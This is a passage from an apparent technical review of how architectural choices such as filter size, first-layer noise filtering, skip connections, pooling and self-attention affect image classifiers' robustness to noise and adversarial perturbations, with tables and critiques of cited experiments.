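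Chen and colleagues kept the augmentation and training schedule the same, but they do not report the small-filter network's accuracy on clean images. Some of the 10-point gap on corrupted images may therefore reflect a generally worse network. They also say they lacked the resources to study kernel size on ImageNet-21K, the larger dataset on which they pretrained RepLKNet. If the small-filter network did not have this pretraining, the comparison overstates the effect of filter size.

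In a second experiment, they trained a small ConvNeXt with five filter sizes on ordinary ImageNet and tested it on two other kinds of difficult image. ImageNet-A contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings and other artistic versions of objects.

| Filter size | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 3 | 79.4% | 5.2% | 28.9% |
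| 7 × 7 | 80.7% | 7.8% | 29.9% |
| 13 × 13 | 81.3% | 9.9% | 31.0% |
| 31 × 31 | 81.4% | 10.2% | 31.3% |
| 51 × 51 | 81.6% | 10.7% | 31.8% |

Most of the improvement came by the time the filters reached 13 by 13. From the smallest filter to the largest, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on ImageNet-R and 2.2 points on clean images, so much of the ImageNet-R gain may come from a better classifier overall. Robustness to corruption does not require very large filters. A larger ConvNeXt with 7 by 7 filters reached 53.2 percent on the severe ImageNet-C images, 4 points more than RepLKNet, with similar clean accuracy (85.8 and 85.2 percent).

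### The first layer

A wide filter in the first layer can average noise before any ReLU rectifies it, which later filters cannot do. If a plain image contains noise with a standard deviation of 1, applying a ReLU directly raises its average by 0.40. Applying a 3 by 3 averaging filter first reduces the rise to 0.13, and a 15 by 15 filter reduces it to 0.03.

Kim and colleagues prove that when the first layer is a low-pass filter, the noise power it lets through falls at least as fast as the inverse square of the filter's width. Doubling the width therefore leaves about a quarter of the noise power or less. The proof assumes that wider filters pass a correspondingly narrower range of low frequencies, which training does not guarantee. It also covers only the noise, and noise sensitivity does not improve if the filter weakens the differences between images just as much.

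They tested the prediction by training 50-layer ResNets with first-layer filters of different widths on their five small image collections. Networks with wider filters classified noisy images more accurately, and the errors fell roughly as the theory predicts.

Kim and colleagues' evidence from vision transformers is less convincing. In a vision transformer, the patch size is also the filter size of the first layer. They ranked 1,174 published models by accuracy on clean images and again on noisy ones, and treated a rise in rank as a sign of robustness. One transformer with 32-pixel patches rose by 506 places, while its counterpart with 16-pixel patches rose by 375.

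But a low starting value leaves more room for an increase. Accuracy fell from 74.9 to 58.4 percent for the 32-pixel model and from 79.2 to 62.2 percent for the 16-pixel model. Both lost about 17 points, and the model with smaller patches remained more accurate. The model with smaller patches was also more accurate on noisy images in every other pair in the same comparison that differed only in patch size.

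Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2024), in *First line of defense*, designed a first layer to filter out noise. It has 256 filters of size 15 by 15, where the original has fewer filters of size 3 by 3, and it takes the maximum over each 5 by 5 neighbourhood. The table compares networks with and without this layer after ordinary training. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 16/255 of the brightness range.

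| Network and images | Clean, original | Clean, new layer | Noisy, original | Noisy, new layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 91.3% | 83.1% | 73.3% | 78.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 87.1% | 44.1% | 80.2% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 92.4% | 80.4% | 75.1% | 67.1% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 65.3% | 54.9% | 34.9% | 48.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-100 | 77.9% | 62.2% | 51.1% | 58.2% |

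Four of the five networks became more accurate on noisy images, but all five lost between 5 and 16 points on clean ones. VGG16 lost so much clean accuracy that it was less accurate on noisy images too. One would expect this from a strong filter that removes useful detail along with noise.

The layer also helped against weak adversarial attacks of 1/255, raising ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack from 12.4 to 55.1 percent. However, the network was slightly more accurate under a 40-step PGD attack than under the single-step FGSM. More steps should do at least as much damage, so the gradients may have guided the PGD attack poorly. The AutoAttack result is more trustworthy because AutoAttack includes a method that does not use gradients.

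On ImageNet, the layer gave no protection without adversarial training. With both, a 50-layer ResNet reached 53.0 percent accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 24.3 percent for a ResNet with adversarial training alone. A different group trained the ResNet without the layer, so the comparison does not isolate the layer's effect.

Max-pooling raises the average of a noisy map, which makes it an odd choice for a noise filter. Suresh and colleagues consider it crucial to their design, but Kim and colleagues found that average pooling after the first layer worked better under noise. The two tests used different networks and noise levels, and Suresh and colleagues changed the filters along with the pooling.

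### Skip connections

A skip connection adds a block's input to the output of its convolutions, so anything in the input goes forward unless the convolutions cancel it. If the convolutions have gain $g$ at some frequency, the whole block has gain $1 + g$, so they must learn a gain of −1 to remove that frequency.

Ten layers of the averaging filter [1, 2, 1]/4, for example, almost completely remove a wave at 3/8 cycle per sample. With a skip connection around each layer, the wave grows to 3.9 times its original height while the average level grows 1,024-fold, so about 0.4 percent of the wave remains relative to the average. Skip connections therefore considerably slow the smoothing of both signal and noise.

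The experiments on RepLKNet also show how much information skip connections can carry. When Chen and colleagues removed a third of the trained network's blocks, leaving only the skip connections in their place, accuracy was still around 75 percent. The accuracy of a basic vision transformer, which also has skip connections, fell close to zero after the same change. The transformer had only about half as many blocks, so each one may have mattered more.

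A broader comparison comes from Fiorentinos, in *Signal to Noise Dynamics and Feature Robustness in Convolutional Neural Networks*. This is an undated master's thesis at Rhodes University in South Africa, completed no earlier than October 2024, the date of its latest web references. It follows the signal-to-noise ratio through nine architectures trained to identify the type of tumour in brain MRI scans. For a feature map, the definition is

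$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\text{mean}(S)}{\text{std}(N)},$$

where $S$ contains the map's values inside the tumour and $N$ its values in the surrounding tissue. At each convolutional layer, a linear classifier also tried to identify the tumour from the layer's values.

On the original scans, the ratio and the linear classifier's accuracy rose together in the early layers of VGG16. In a 50-layer ResNet, the ratio peaked early and then declined while accuracy kept rising. In DenseNet121, where each layer receives the maps of all earlier layers in its group, there was no consistent relationship between the two.

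Fiorentinos then added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 to the scans. Accuracy in both VGG networks still rose to almost 100 percent in the last layers, but the ratio now fell with depth, so it no longer tracked accuracy even in these networks. ResNet recovered less steadily, and DenseNet remained inaccurate throughout. The thesis attributes these differences to skip and dense connections, which carry noise forward along with useful features.

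Xception and EfficientNet-B0 make this explanation doubtful. Xception has skip connections and was one of the most accurate networks under noise. The thesis attributes this to its separable convolutions, which filter each channel on its own before mixing them, but EfficientNet-B0 also uses separable convolutions and did badly.

The ratio is hard to interpret. If the tumour region has an average of 2 and the surrounding tissue has a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 3 decibels. Adding 2 to every value raises the ratio to 6 decibels, although the tumour is no easier to distinguish. The definition also treats normal differences between healthy tissues as noise.

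The thesis used a single set of scans, chose the training settings separately for each architecture, and tested only Gaussian noise. It compared complete architectures, so it cannot isolate the effect of skip connections. A controlled test would remove them from one network and retrain it, but very deep networks are hard to train without them.

Skip connections may also matter for theories of frequency sensitivity, since the predictions of Godfrey and colleagues about weight decay failed on ResNets.

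### Final pooling and map size

Global average pooling averages more values when the final map is larger. If the noise in each cell is independent, averaging a 7 by 7 map divides the noise's standard deviation by 7, and averaging a 14 by 14 map divides it by 14. Global max pooling tends to pick up more noise as the map grows. With noise of standard deviation 1 on an otherwise flat map, the expected maximum is about 2.2 for 49 cells and 2.7 for 196.

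*Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for adversarial perturbations. Its theoretical analysis finds that larger maps improve resistance to perturbations when followed by average pooling, but not when followed by max-pooling. Enlarging the maps, either by enlarging the input image or by reducing the stride of some layers, improved both clean accuracy and adversarial robustness in AlexNet, VGG and two kinds of 18-layer ResNet.

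The networks with larger final maps resisted attacks better, even though larger maps can hold finer detail. This counts against the idea that coarse final maps make a network robust.

The benefit for random noise is probably smaller than calculated. Neighbouring cells in a deep map depend on many of the same pixels, so their noise is not independent, and averaging does not remove the positive shift that a ReLU has already added. Changing the stride can also reduce aliasing, and it makes later filters cover a smaller part of the image. Both effects could change robustness independently of the final average.

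Grabinski compared pooling methods in small networks that classify handwritten digits. After adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.9 percent with average pooling and 25.1 percent with max-pooling. The standard deviation over three runs was 35.6 points for average pooling, so this is weak evidence that average pooling is more robust. The networks with average pooling also had the most aliasing after adversarial training, so differences in aliasing are unlikely to explain their higher accuracy.

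Higher input resolution can make a network less accurate on images with random noise. Kim and colleagues list 12 pairs of vision transformers that differ only in input resolution. The higher-resolution model was always more accurate on clean images, but the lower-resolution one was more accurate on noisy images in 9 of the 12 pairs. This is consistent with the result on map size, because shrinking a noisy image averages some of the noise away, while enlarging one adds neither detail nor noise and only gives the network larger maps.

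### Self-attention

Self-attention tends to smooth the maps because it averages over positions. Wang and colleagues prove that applying the same attention weights repeatedly eventually leaves only the map's average level. How fast this happens depends on the weights. Suppose half of each position's attention weight goes to itself and the rest is spread evenly over the map. After 12 layers, 0.02 percent of the variation between positions remains, compared with 89 percent if each position's weight on itself is 99 percent.

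For a single layer, they derive an upper limit on the variation that can remain. If $H(X)$ is the part of the maps $X$ that excludes their averages, then

$$\|H(\mathrm{SA}(X))\| \le \sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\|W_V\|\;\|H(X)\|.$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, α is the largest attention score in absolute value, and $W_V$ is a learned matrix that mixes the channels. With 196 positions and α = 1, the square root is about 2.7. The formula then guarantees smoothing only if $\|W_V\|$ is below 0.37, so it doesn't rule out a trained layer increasing the variation. This is consistent with Park and Kim's finding that attention weakened high frequencies in most blocks but not in the earliest ones.

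Skip connections also slow the smoothing here. In the example where each position puts half of its attention on itself, they raise the variation left after 12 layers, relative to the average level, from 0.02 to 3.2 percent.

When smoothing goes too far, the values at different positions become nearly identical, and the network loses the information about what is where in the image. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why, in earlier research, a 32-layer vision transformer was less accurate than a 24-layer one. They propose splitting the attention weights into a uniform average and a remainder, then amplifying the remainder by a learned factor. A second method does the same for the feature maps. These methods raised accuracy by up to 1.1 percent in DeiT, a standard vision transformer, and by up to 0.5 percent in Swin. The gains were measured on clean images, so they show that variation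 between positions helps classification, but they don't show how it affects noise.

Designs that combine attention with features of convolutional networks recover some of the lost detail. Bai and colleagues compared a basic vision transformer with ConViT, whose attention behaves like convolution at the start of training, and with Swin and Twins, which shrink their feature maps in stages. All four were similarly accurate on images containing only low frequencies, but the three modified designs were more accurate on images containing only high frequencies. Their accuracy on ordinary images was 82.3 to 83.7 percent, compared with 82.0 percent for the basic transformer.

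Training alone can have a similar effect. Bai and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer with three augmentations. RandAugment helped most on high-frequency images and least on low-frequency ones. CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, had the opposite pattern. In another experiment, adversarial training with high-frequency perturbations raised clean accuracy from 82.0 to 83.0 percent, while low-frequency perturbations gave 81.9 percent. A difference in frequency use between a transformer and a ResNet is therefore weak evidence about the effect of attention unless both had the same training.

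The scaling of the input can also change how accurately a network classifies noisy images. Before classification, programs subtract a constant from each pixel value and divide by another. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer to recognise breeds of cats and dogs. It was 76.3 percent accurate on noisy images with CLIP's usual constants and 87.2 percent accurate with another common set. They attribute the difference to CLIP's smaller divisors, which enlarge the noise before it reaches the network. But the same division also enlarges the image, so this cannot be the full explanation.

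The comparison of ResNets with and without the non-local blocks of Xie and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test of attention in a convolutional network. The blocks gave little or no benefit under the strongest attacks.

The table summarises the evidence for each factor.

| Factor | Expected effect | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Larger filters throughout | Sharper separation of frequencies, but more accumulation of rectified noise | Accuracy loss from high-frequency noise fell from 10.6 to 5.0 points | Moderate: one pair of networks, whose pretraining may differ |
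| Wider first-layer filters | Less noise reaches the first ReLU | Better accuracy under noise in ResNets, but not in transformers with larger patches | Moderate for ResNets, weak for transformers |
| Noise-filtering first layer | Less noise and less fine detail | Better accuracy under noise in four of five networks; clean accuracy fell by 5 to 16 points | Moderate: three changes made together |
| Skip connections | Fine detail and noise both go forward | Mixed results across nine architectures | Weak: one dataset and no controlled removal |
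| Larger maps before average pooling | Noise averages out over more cells | Better adversarial robustness in four architectures | Moderate for attacks, weak for random noise |
| Self-attention | Less variation between positions | Smoother maps in most blocks; no lasting gain in robustness when added to a ResNet | Good for spectra, weak for noise |
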